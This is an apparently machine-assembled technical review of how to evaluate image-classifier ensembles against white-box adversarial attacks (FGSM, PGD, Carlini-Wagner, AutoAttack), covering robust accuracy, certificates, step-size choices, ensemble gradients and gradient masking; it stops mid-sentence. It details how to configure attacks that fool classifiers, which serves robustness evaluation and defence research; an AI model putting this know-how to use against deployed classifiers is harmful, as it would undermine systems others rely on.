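# Measuring the robustness of model ensembles when white-box attacks target a single member: FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack compared

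## Ensembles, white-box attacks and what robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and shifts the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the network then gives a different label. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example for an input $x$ with true label $y$ as a nearby input $x'$ for which the classifier's answer $f(x')$ differs from $y$.

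An ensemble is a classifier that combines several trained networks, called members. People used ensembles to improve accuracy well before researchers studied adversarial examples. Ensembles might also improve security because an image that fools one member may not fool the others, which can then correct the mistake. How well this works has to be measured, and the result depends heavily on which model the attacker computed the attack against and which model's errors the evaluator counted.

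Both choices arise with white-box attacks, where the attacker knows a model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to a small change in each pixel. Four such attacks are standard. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along the gradient, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the input, and AutoAttack runs a fixed series of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

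### Four ways to combine members

Each member $i$ produces a score $z_i(x)_c$ for every class $c$. These raw scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities $p_i(x)_c$. Member $i$'s own prediction $f_i(x)$ is the class with its highest score. With $n$ members, the common combination rules are these:

| Combination rule | Ensemble's prediction $F(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Average the logits | $\arg\max_c \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i(x)_c$ |
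| Average the probabilities | $\arg\max_c \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(x)_c$ |
| Majority vote | $\arg\max_c \#\{i : f_i(x)=c\}$ |
| Draw one member at random | $f_I(x)$, with $I$ uniform on $1,\dots,n$ |

The rules can disagree on the same image. Suppose an ensemble has three members and two classes, and define a member's margin as the true class's logit minus the other class's logit, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. If the margins are 2, 2 and −10, their average is −2, so the logit-averaging ensemble is wrong. The members give the true class probabilities of about 0.88, 0.88 and almost 0, which average to 0.59, so the probability-averaging ensemble is right. A majority vote is right by two to one, and a random draw is right two times in three. An attacker who can reach only the third member can change a logit average much more than a probability average, because logits are unbounded,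 while one member can lower the average probability of the true class by at most 1/3.

Some ensembles can also refuse to answer. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) defines a majority rule, which rejects the input unless more than half of the members agree, and a unanimity rule, which rejects it on any disagreement. Under either rule, the attacker has to make enough members give the *same* wrong class, because a split vote leads to a rejection, which does not count as an error. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (Adam and Speciel, 2020) similarly counts an attack as successful only when every member gives the same wrong class. Logit averaging is also wrong in that case, but it can be wrong even when some members are right. For the same attacked images, the all-members convention therefore never makes an ensemble look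 less robust than logit averaging would, and it often makes the ensemble look more robust.

### The norm bound and robust accuracy

Without a limit on the change, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Evaluators fix a norm bound, $\varepsilon$, and allow only inputs $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original input. The bound is meant to keep the true label the same for every allowed input. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change to each pixel value, while the $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that uses $\ell_\infty$ bounds of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet pictures, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

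This is a narrow model of what real attackers do, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under these simplified conditions will almost certainly fail under more complicated ones.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right for *every* allowed change. If $B_\varepsilon(x_k)$ is the set of allowed inputs around test image $x_k$, and there are $N$ images, then

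$$R^*(F)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[F(x')=y_k\ \text{for every}\ x'\in B_\varepsilon(x_k)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1$ stands for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute this exactly for networks of practical size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. What an evaluator can do is run an attack $A$, which returns one allowed input $A(x_k)$ for each image, and count how many the classifier still gets right:

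$$R_A(F)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[F(A(x_k))=y_k\big].$$

If the classifier gets an image right for every allowed input, it also gets it right for $A(x_k)$. Each term of the first sum is therefore at most the matching term of the second, so $R^*(F)\le R_A(F)$. The number in a results table, which papers also call robust accuracy, is an upper bound on the worst-case figure.

A weaker attack gives a looser bound. An attack with a bad step size or too few steps will miss adversarial examples. Attacks can also miss them because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist nearby. One symptom, according to Carlini and colleagues, is that a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one. The white-box attacker has strictly more information, so it should do at least as well unless something is wrong with the gradients. *Evaluating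 the Evaluators* (2025) warns that a model which looks robust under a suboptimal attack may still be easy to fool with a better one.

Many papers report attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. *RobustBlack* (2024) points out that success rate equals one minus robust accuracy for a model with 100% accuracy on unaltered images. For other models this may not hold, because mistakes the model makes without any attack also lower its robust accuracy.

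### Certificates bound it from below

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the prediction on a given image. The share of test images that are both correct and certified is a lower bound on $R^*(F)$, often well below the true value. For ensembles, Jonas and Evans showed that certifying the members jointly works better than certifying them separately. An averaging ensemble is a single larger network with one extra linear layer, so an existing certifier can run on it. Using tiny networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.1, they certified 72.7% of test images for one network, 78.1% for the average of two and 85.6% for the average of ten, each of the ten trained to resist attacks on one particular digit. Certifying five members separately and requiring a majority to pass certified almost nothing, because this method ignores that the attacker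 must fool several members with the same image. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) certifies ensembles of larger networks by randomised smoothing, which takes the most frequent prediction over many noisy copies of the input. The frequency of that prediction gives an $\ell_2$ radius within which, with high statistical confidence, the prediction cannot change. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and the lowest noise level, the best ensemble variant reaches 51% certified accuracy, against 37% for a single smoothed network.

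If an attack pushes measured accuracy below the certified figure, the certificate must be wrong. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) found this in cascading ensembles, which query their members in a fixed order and return the answer of the first one that can certify its own prediction. One such ensemble had a certified accuracy of 97%, but its accuracy fell to as little as 11% under a purpose-built attack. Each member's certificate was sound, but the ensemble's was not, because a small change to the image can alter which member answers.

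### Which model to attack, and whose errors to count

Few robustness certificates exist for ensembles, so nearly all the published evidence consists of upper bounds on robust accuracy obtained from attacks. An evaluator can produce such a bound in three natural ways. The first is to attack one member and count that member's errors, which gives the member score. The second is to count the ensemble's errors on the same attacked images. The third is to attack jointly, using all members or the combined output, and count the ensemble's errors. A joint attack needs a single quantity to optimize, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, lists the usual options: averaging the members' probabilities, their logits or their losses.

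Counting an ensemble's errors under a single-member attack tests transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example computed on one model also fools another. Transfer is common, even between networks with different architectures and training sets. For a pool of $M$ deterministic models, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, define the transfer coverage of an attack computed on model $j$ as the share of the $M$ models that its output fools. Joint coverage generalizes this to an attack computed on a chosen set of models. Both measures count fooled models, so they do not determine an averaging ensemble's prediction, which also depends on the sizes of the models' margins.

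The earlier inequality requires only that $A(x_k)$ lie within the norm bound, regardless of how it was produced. An ensemble's accuracy under a single-member attack is therefore an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, which it may overstate. This assumes the same norm bound and a deterministic ensemble. If the ensemble draws a member at random, it can classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, which is partly why Croce and colleagues keep randomised models off their leaderboard. A joint attack also gives an upper bound. It is usually tighter because the attack directly targets the quantity that decides the ensemble's answer, but a badly run joint attack can give a looser bound than a good transferred one.

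The member score is a different matter. It bounds the worst-case accuracy of that member, and nothing ties this number to the ensemble's.

Published comparisons sometimes mix these pairings. In one experiment, Sadig and colleagues attacked one network at a time and measured success across the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.03, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against their ensemble, 60.10% against a rival ensemble and 96.56% against a single smoothed network. In the last case, the evaluators attacked the same network they scored. The drop from 96.56% to 46% therefore combines any effect of the ensemble with the effect of switching from a direct attack to a transferred one, and the comparison includes no joint attack to separate the two. The experiment also used only three of AutoAttack's four parts, against a defence that adds noise to obscure its gradients. The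 46% and 60.10% figures are comparable with each other as measures of transfer.

### A two-member example

A toy case shows the errors in both directions. An image has two pixels that the attacker can change, by amounts $a$ and $b$, each at most 0.15 in size. The ensemble has two members and averages their logits, with margins

$$m_1 = 1+10a,\qquad m_2 = 1+10b,$$

so it is correct when $(m_1+m_2)/2$ is positive. On the unaltered image both margins are 1.

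An attack on the first member alone sets $a=-0.15$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, because that member's margin depends only on $a$. The margins become −0.5 and 1, so the first member is wrong, but the average is 0.25 and the ensemble is still right. An attack on both members sets $a=b=-0.15$, which lowers both margins and their average to −0.5, and the ensemble fails. Evaluating with only the single-member attack would therefore wrongly count this image as robust. More steps or a better step size would not help, since the attack on the first member is already optimal. Averaging probabilities instead of margins gives the same outcomes. The members assign the true class probabilities of about 0.38 and 0.73 under the single-member attack, an average of 0.55, and about 0.38 each under the joint attack.

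If the second margin is instead $m_2=1-10a$, the first member still misclassifies the image at $a=-0.15$, and the second misclassifies it at $a=+0.15$. Each member, attacked and scored alone, therefore has a robust accuracy of zero on this image. The average margin is $(1+10a+1-10a)/2=1$ for every $a$, so the ensemble's robust accuracy on the image is one, and the member score understates it by the largest possible amount. Certifying the members one by one would also understate the ensemble's robustness.

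The member score can also be too high, because a robust member can belong to a fragile ensemble. Suppose that the first margin is 1 regardless of the input and the second is $1+30b$. An attack on the first member cannot succeed, so the member score is 100%. But with $b=-0.15$ the second margin is −3.5 and the average is −1.25, so the ensemble is wrong.

These cases differ in whether the members' weaknesses overlap, and in how large the margins are where they do. Adam and Speciel treat the overlap as the intersection of the members' sets of adversarial examples around an image, which a good ensemble keeps small. In the first version of the toy example, the sets are $a<-0.1$ and $b<-0.1$, which overlap in a corner that only a joint attacker has reason to look for. In the second version, they are $a<-0.1$ and $a>0.1$, which do not overlap.

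Small overlap doesn't guarantee a useful ensemble, though. Adam and Speciel describe an ensemble with one member per class, where each member always predicts its own class. One member is always right, so no attacker can fool all of them at once, but the ensemble is worthless. Three copies of a single well-defended network overlap completely and may still outperform three varied but weak ones.

An evaluator also cannot infer the overlap from the member scores. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 varied MNIST classifiers and trained them further on digits labelled by a common teacher network. Afterwards, a PGD attacker needed substantially fewer distinct images to compromise 85% of the pool, while the success rate of attacks on individual models showed no noticeable decrease. The attacker in that experiment could use several images against the pool, whereas an attacker on an ensemble must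 use a single image, but the point about member scores also applies to ensembles.

### Worst case per image, over several attacks

An evaluator who has run several attacks has to merge the results, and the right way is image by image. An image counts as robust only if the ensemble gets it right under all of the attacks. Suppose that the evaluator attacks two members separately and scores the ensemble each time on four images:

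| Image | Attack on member 1 | Attack on member 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | correct | correct | correct |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The lower of the two columns gives 50%, but an attacker can choose a different attack for each image, which brings the figure down to 25%. Carlini and colleagues write this per-image worst case as the mean over images of the minimum over attacks, which is never higher than the minimum over attacks of the mean. They add that in practice the strongest attack alone often comes very close to it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks (2020)*, which introduced AutoAttack (an ensemble of attacks, not of models), reports that attacks yielding similar robust accuracy can succeed on different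 images. AutoAttack finds the per-image worst case with less computation by running each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Combining results per image would probably matter more when the attacks target separate members, at least if the members fail on different images.

On a deterministic ensemble, the 25% is still only an upper bound, because attacking each member in turn can miss adversarial examples that a joint attack would find. Image 4 could be the first toy example, where attacking either member alone leaves an average margin of 0.25 but attacking both together succeeds.

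### When one member is the right target

Scoring an ensemble on attacks against a single member measures the right thing only when the attacker has access to just that member. For example, a company might combine a publicly downloadable network with two that it trained itself and keeps private. An attacker could realistically download the public network and attack it, so the ensemble's accuracy on the resulting images is the relevant number. That number should be labelled as a transfer result, because a white-box evaluation, as Carlini and colleagues use the term, assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the system, which for an ensemble means all of its members and the combination rule.

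The plain attack may overstate the ensemble's robustness even in the company's case. The attacker can look for examples that the public network misclassifies with high confidence, since these transfer better, or can train substitutes for the private members and attack the whole collection. Carlini and colleagues recommend both to anyone who tests a defence by transfer. They also say that a defender's secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A private network's weights probably meet neither condition, given the cost of training a new one.

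An ensemble is also not guaranteed to do well when the attacker can only use transferred attacks. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested this on network intrusion detectors rather than image classifiers. Under transferred attacks, its ordinary ensembles averaged a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0.87, lower than some individual models, including a plain neural network.

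## How FGSM and PGD are configured

FGSM and PGD both search for an allowed change to the input that raises a loss, which is high when the model does badly. The loss is usually cross-entropy, $L(x,y)=-\log p(x)_y$, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. FGSM computes the gradient of this loss once, and PGD recomputes it after every small step.

### One step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM, which outputs

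$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near $x$. If $g$ is the gradient and $\delta$ the change to the input, then $L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+\sum_j g_j\delta_j$. The $\ell_\infty$ bound limits each $\delta_j$ independently to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can maximize each term separately. The best choice is $+\varepsilon$ where $g_j$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_j|g_j|$. Because the sum has a term for every pixel, many invisible changes can add up to a large effect.

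For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the exact optimal perturbation. For a neural network, how close it gets depends on how nearly linear the loss is over a distance of $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear, and a single step with $\varepsilon=0.25$ did give one of their MNIST networks an error rate of 89.4%. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction, where the attack assumes linearity, than along a random one.

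A single-step attack can get weaker as $\varepsilon$ grows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, with a single step towards the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. Accuracy was 30.8% at $\varepsilon=2$ (with pixels from 0 to 255), 27.2% at 4 and at 8, and 29.5% at 16. Worst-case accuracy can't rise with $\varepsilon$, because a larger bound allows everything that a smaller one does, so the single step evidently jumped past adversarial examples that lay closer to the image. With many smaller steps, accuracy fell from 23.3% at $\varepsilon=2$ to 0.7% at 16.

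### Many steps

The basic iterative method (BIM), also in the paper by Kurakin and colleagues, starts at the original image and repeats the FGSM step with a small step size $\alpha$. After every step, it clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. They used $\alpha=1$ on the 0–255 scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\varepsilon+4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$.

PGD adds a random start. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, $x_0$ is a random point within the norm bound, and then

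$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\, s_t\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the step direction and the projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the allowed set. In their 2020 paper on adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues define $s_t$ for any norm as the direction of unit length that raises the loss fastest. For the two common norms this gives:

| | Step direction $s_t$ | Projection of a point $u$ |
|---|---|---|
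| $\ell_\infty$ | $\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$ | clip each $u_j$ to $[x_j-\varepsilon,\;x_j+\varepsilon]$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\nabla L/\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2$ | if $\lVert u-x\rVert_2>\varepsilon$, replace $u$ by $x+\varepsilon\,(u-x)/\lVert u-x\rVert_2$ |

With an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.03, for example, the projection moves a pixel that started at 0.50 and has reached 0.54 back to 0.53. With an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.25, a change of (0.3, 0.4) to two pixels has length 0.5, so the projection halves it to (0.15, 0.2). In both cases the attack also has to keep pixels within the valid range.

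Mądry and colleagues chose these settings:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 255 |
| $\ell_\infty$ bound $\varepsilon$ | 0.3 | 8 |
| Step size | 0.01 | 2 |
| Steps in training | 40 | 7 |
| Strongest PGD evaluation | 100 steps, 20 restarts | 20 steps |

The table includes a training row because they also used PGD for adversarial training, in which the network learns from new adversarial examples computed throughout training.

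### Choosing the settings

The bound $\varepsilon$ is easy to set on the wrong pixel scale. A bound of 8 on the 0–255 scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0–1 scale. Entering 8 for a model that expects pixels between 0 and 1 lets the attacker replace the whole image, while entering 0.031 for a model that expects 0 to 255 allows almost no attack. Preprocessing can cause the same mistake less noticeably. If the attack runs on pixels that have been divided by their standard deviation, $\varepsilon$ must be divided by it too. Goodfellow and colleagues used $\varepsilon=0.1$ on CIFAR-10 images preprocessed to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their bound isn't comparable with 0.1 on raw pixels.

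A bound of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale is a useful check because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.7$ after testing only with FGSM.

Step size and number of steps have to fit together. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, state the minimum: with $k$ steps, the step size should be at least $\varepsilon/k$, so that

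$$k\,\alpha\ge\varepsilon.$$

The number of steps times the step size must be at least $\varepsilon$, or the attack can't get from the original image to the edge of the allowed set. With $\varepsilon=8/255$, ten steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel by at most 5/255, so the published figure would describe a smaller bound. Eight steps of 1/255 give a product of exactly $\varepsilon$, but a pixel reaches the bound only if its gradient keeps the same sign at all eight steps. With one reversal it ends at 6/255. PGD takes several steps in order to follow the gradient as the image changes, so the product should be comfortably larger than $\varepsilon$. The strongest CIFAR-10 setting of Mądry and colleagues has a product of $5\varepsilon$.

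A random start increases the distance the attack must be able to cover, because a pixel that starts at $-\varepsilon$ must travel $2\varepsilon$ to reach the other side. The 7-step CIFAR-10 setting allows 14 units of travel, but the worst-placed pixels need 16. The 20-step setting allows 40. Steps can also be too large. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, any step of $2\varepsilon$ or more sends every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range, so the attack jumps between corners of the allowed set and never tests points inside it. AutoAttack adjusts its step size automatically, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

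More steps and more restarts both lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The evaluator can check whether a run was long enough by plotting the loss at each step. If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack needed more steps. In Mądry and colleagues' plots the loss levelled off quickly, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, the final losses for each image were very similar. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. But restarts still changed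 accuracy by a few points, and the experiments covered only single networks. In Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 study, the optimizer or its settings, such as the number of steps, made a difference for some defences, including a diversity-trained ensemble.

The random start also helps with one kind of gradient masking. In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues studied an Inception v3 adversarially trained with one-step attacks. Its loss was sharply curved close to each image, so the gradient at the image pointed in a poor direction. The network's error rate was 26.6% on one-step examples computed on the network itself and 35–36% on those computed on other networks. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the direct attack much stronger. A network like this is a bad choice for a single-member attack, since the examples computed on it also transferred less well. They caused 31.1% error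 on a different network, Inception v4, against 39.2% for examples from an ordinarily trained Inception v3.

The evaluator must also decide which of PGD's iterates to score. Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, so a mistake at any iterate within the bound counts, even if the model classifies the last one correctly. For an ensemble, the evaluator should check the ensemble's own prediction at each iterate and continue the attack after the targeted member fails. For example, suppose the attacker may change one pixel by $a$, at most 0.15 in size. Two members have margins $1+10a$ and $1+4a$, and the ensemble averages them. An attack on the first member that stops as soon as it succeeds ends just below $a=-0.1$, where the average margin is about 0.3 and the ensemble is right. If the attack continues to $a=-0.15$, the margins are −0.5 and 0.4, their average is −0.05, and the ensemble is wrong.

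Choosing the best iterate in this way assumes that the attacker can see the ensemble's predictions. If the test is meant to represent an attacker who has access to only one public member, the evaluator should decide in advance which iterate to submit.

### When cross-entropy gradients fail

With two classes and a margin $m$, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L=-q\,\nabla_x m,\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

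where $q$ is the probability of the wrong class. The attacker wants to follow $-\nabla_x m$, and $q$ only scales it. A margin of 5 makes $q$ about 0.007, and a margin of 20 makes it about $2\times10^{-9}$. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't matter to FGSM or to PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, since both use only the sign.

In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of 20. The software computes the gradient with respect to the true class's logit by subtracting 1 from that probability, so it gets 0. The wrong class's logit still receives its tiny gradient, so the attack is computed only from the wrong class's score, which can reverse the gradient's sign for some pixels. At margins above about 104, $q$ itself underflows to zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

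*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses these errors for any number of classes. Until the attack succeeds, the useful part of the gradient is the part that closes the gap between the two largest logits, and its size is proportional to one minus the top class's probability. Rounding error is therefore largest, relative to the useful part, when the model is most confident. To reduce this error, Yu and colleagues divide all the logits by the current gap, treated as a constant, and multiply them by a chosen factor $t$ before computing the loss. An earlier version of the method used $t=1$, and the 2025 paper derives the value that minimizes the worst-case relative error. With two classes, this value maximizes $t/(1+e^t)$, which gives $t\approx1.28$. The useful gradient is only about 4% larger than at $t=1$,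 so in the two-class case nearly all the benefit comes from dividing by the gap rather than from the choice of $t$. Yu and colleagues report that the new loss gives stronger attacks than cross-entropy, margin-type losses and their own earlier version on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

A margin loss avoids the problem more simply, because its gradient doesn't shrink as the model grows confident, but it isn't always stronger. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps with a margin loss and 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy. An evaluator with time for both can keep the worse result for each image.

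### Forming the gradient of an ensemble

The usual objectives for a joint attack, which average the members' losses, logits or probabilities, may sound like three versions of one thing, but their gradients differ. For two members and two classes, let $p_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives the true class and $q_i=1-p_i$. If the attack uses cross-entropy, the gradients are

$$
\begin{aligned}
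\text{average the losses:}\quad & -\tfrac12\,(q_1\nabla m_1+q_2\nabla m_2)\\
\text{average the logits:}\quad & -\tfrac12\,\bar q\,(\nabla m_1+\nabla m_2)\\
\text{average the probabilities:}\quad & -\frac{p_1q_1\nabla m_1+p_2q_2\nabla m_2}{p_1+p_2}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\bar q$ is the wrong class's probability at the average margin. Averaging logits gives both members equal weight. Averaging losses gives most weight to the member that is most wrong, and averaging probabilities favours members that are undecided. When the two margins are equal, all three gradients point the same way.

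They can part company once one member has been fooled. Suppose the margins are 5 and −3, so that the ensemble is still right whether it averages logits or probabilities. The attacker can change two pixels by up to 0.2. Each unit of increase in pixel A changes the margins by −10 and +1, and each unit of increase in pixel B changes them by −4 and +1. One FGSM step then gives:

| Gradient from | Weights of members 1 and 2 | Change to A, B | New average margin | New average probability of true class |
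|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 : 142 | −0.2, −0.2 | 2.2 | 0.52 |
| Average logits | 1 : 1 | +0.2, +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.48 |
| Average probabilities | 1 : 6.8 | +0.2, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

Each gradient produces a different image. Averaging the losses directs the step at the member that is already wrong and moves the logit-averaging ensemble further from an error. Only the gradient of the average logits makes the ensemble misclassify the image. It does so even if the ensemble averages probabilities, although the gradient of the average probability matches that ensemble's rule and is the best direction for a very small step. The other gradients might succeed over several steps. Still, it seems wise to start with the gradient that matches the combination rule, try the others as well, and score each image by its worst case. A paper that reports "PGD on the ensemble" without saying what it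 averaged omits a setting that can change the result.

In an early comparison of joint and single-member attacks, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds and attacked them with $\varepsilon=0.25$. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted all the members and 87.9% when it targeted one. The gap is small, probably because undefended networks with the same architecture and training data share most of their weaknesses, and because both attacks left the ensemble with little accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues do not specify how they combined the members' gradients.

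### Do more steps help an attack transfer?

More steps nearly always make an attack stronger against the network it was computed on. Their effect on other networks is less certain. Kurakin and colleagues computed examples on one Inception v3 with $\varepsilon=16$ and tested them on a second copy trained from a different random seed, using 1,000 images:

| Attack | Error of the attacked network | Error of the other network | Other network's error on images that fooled the first |
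|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| BIM | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Iterated attack towards the least likely class | 100% | 32% | 13% |

They suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the network they are computed on. The common statement that one-step examples transfer better is based on the last column, which leaves out images that the first network got wrong from the start and images on which the attack against it failed. An ensemble score covers all the test images, so the third column is more useful for evaluating ensembles. In that column FGSM and BIM are level, although FGSM led by up to ten points for some other pairs of networks in the same experiment.

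Later results are mixed too. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) found that FGSM examples transfer better than examples from iterative FGSM with four or more steps. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) found that larger steps worked better against undefended target networks and smaller steps against defended ones. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on examples from an independently trained copy. Its accuracy was 67.0% under FGSM and 64.2% under 7-step PGD, so the extra steps strengthened the attack. Perhaps adversarially trained networks have fewer quirks that an iterative attack can overfit to.

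In a single-member attack, the settings that lower the member's score most may therefore not lower the ensemble's score most. Tuning the number of steps on the member could produce a nearly perfect attack on it but a rather weak one on the ensemble. It is safer to run FGSM and PGD with several step counts, then take the ensemble's worst result for each image. A joint attack largely avoids this problem because it is scored on the same model it attacks.

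### When FGSM beats PGD

When the attacked model is also the one being scored, PGD should leave accuracy no higher than FGSM does at the same $\varepsilon$, because PGD can move in the FGSM direction and then correct its course. Higher accuracy under PGD suggests a problem with the search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an iterative attack stuck at a local optimum as the likely cause. Bugs or a step size that breaks the reach rule can also cause it.

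SABRE, a published defence that filters the input before classifying it, had higher reported accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. On a speech dataset, its accuracy was 83.57% with no attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20-step PGD. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced this pattern to a bug in the evaluation code, which replaced the filter's real gradient with a crude approximation that the attack did not need. After Carlini removed the line that did this, accuracy on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$ fell below 5% with 7 attack steps and to 0% with 100. In a later release of the code, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, and he brought it down to 4% by reversing the sign of the step size.

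Accuracy that is much higher under FGSM than under PGD is also a warning that the FGSM score may be misleading. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples with $\varepsilon=16/255$. Its accuracy was 71.0% on unaltered images, but at 8/255 it was 77.0% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, so FGSM seemed to improve it. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to build its change, and a network trained on such changes can learn to infer the label from them. An FGSM score is therefore almost useless for judging the robustness of a network like this.

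An evaluation can pass this comparison and still be unsound. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) examined four defences with overstated robustness, and neither this comparison nor the other standard checks for masked gradients clearly showed a problem. In those models, one term of the loss dominated the gradient and steered the attack in a poor direction without blocking it.

When an attack targets a single member, evaluators should compare FGSM and PGD by their success against that member. If FGSM is more successful, they should check for a fault in the attack or masked gradients. If PGD is more successful against the member but FGSM is more successful against the ensemble, this doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, since PGD may have overfitted to that member.

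## How the Carlini-Wagner attack is configured

The Carlini-Wagner attack has no preset norm bound and looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, whereas PGD looks for any misclassified input within a given bound. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) designed the attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried. Because it stops at the smallest successful change, it is better suited to measuring one model's robustness than to testing transfer from one member to an ensemble.

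### The objective

The attacker would like to minimize the size of the change $\delta$, subject to the model being wrong on $x+\delta$. Optimizers handle that condition badly because it is highly non-linear, so Carlini and Wagner turn it into a penalty:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\,f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(z(x')_y-\max_{i\ne y}z(x')_i,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $z$ are the logits and $y$ is the true class, so $f$ is the true class's margin with a floor at $-\kappa$. With $\kappa=0$, the penalty is positive while the model is right and zero once it is wrong. The constant $c$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the distance. This version is untargeted, whereas the attack in the original paper targets a chosen wrong class $t$ and uses the gap between the largest other logit and $t$'s logit.

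Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $f$ on MNIST. With random target classes, the attack succeeded on every test instance when $f$ used the margin between logits, but on only 44% when $f$ used the same margin between softmax probabilities. Probabilities hardly change near the original image, so the attack needs a very large $c$ to move away from it. For one probability-based candidate, the average $c$ was a million. Further from the image, the gradient grows quickly, and the same $c$ then makes the distance term negligible.

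The changed image must also have valid pixels. Instead of clipping them, the attack writes each pixel as

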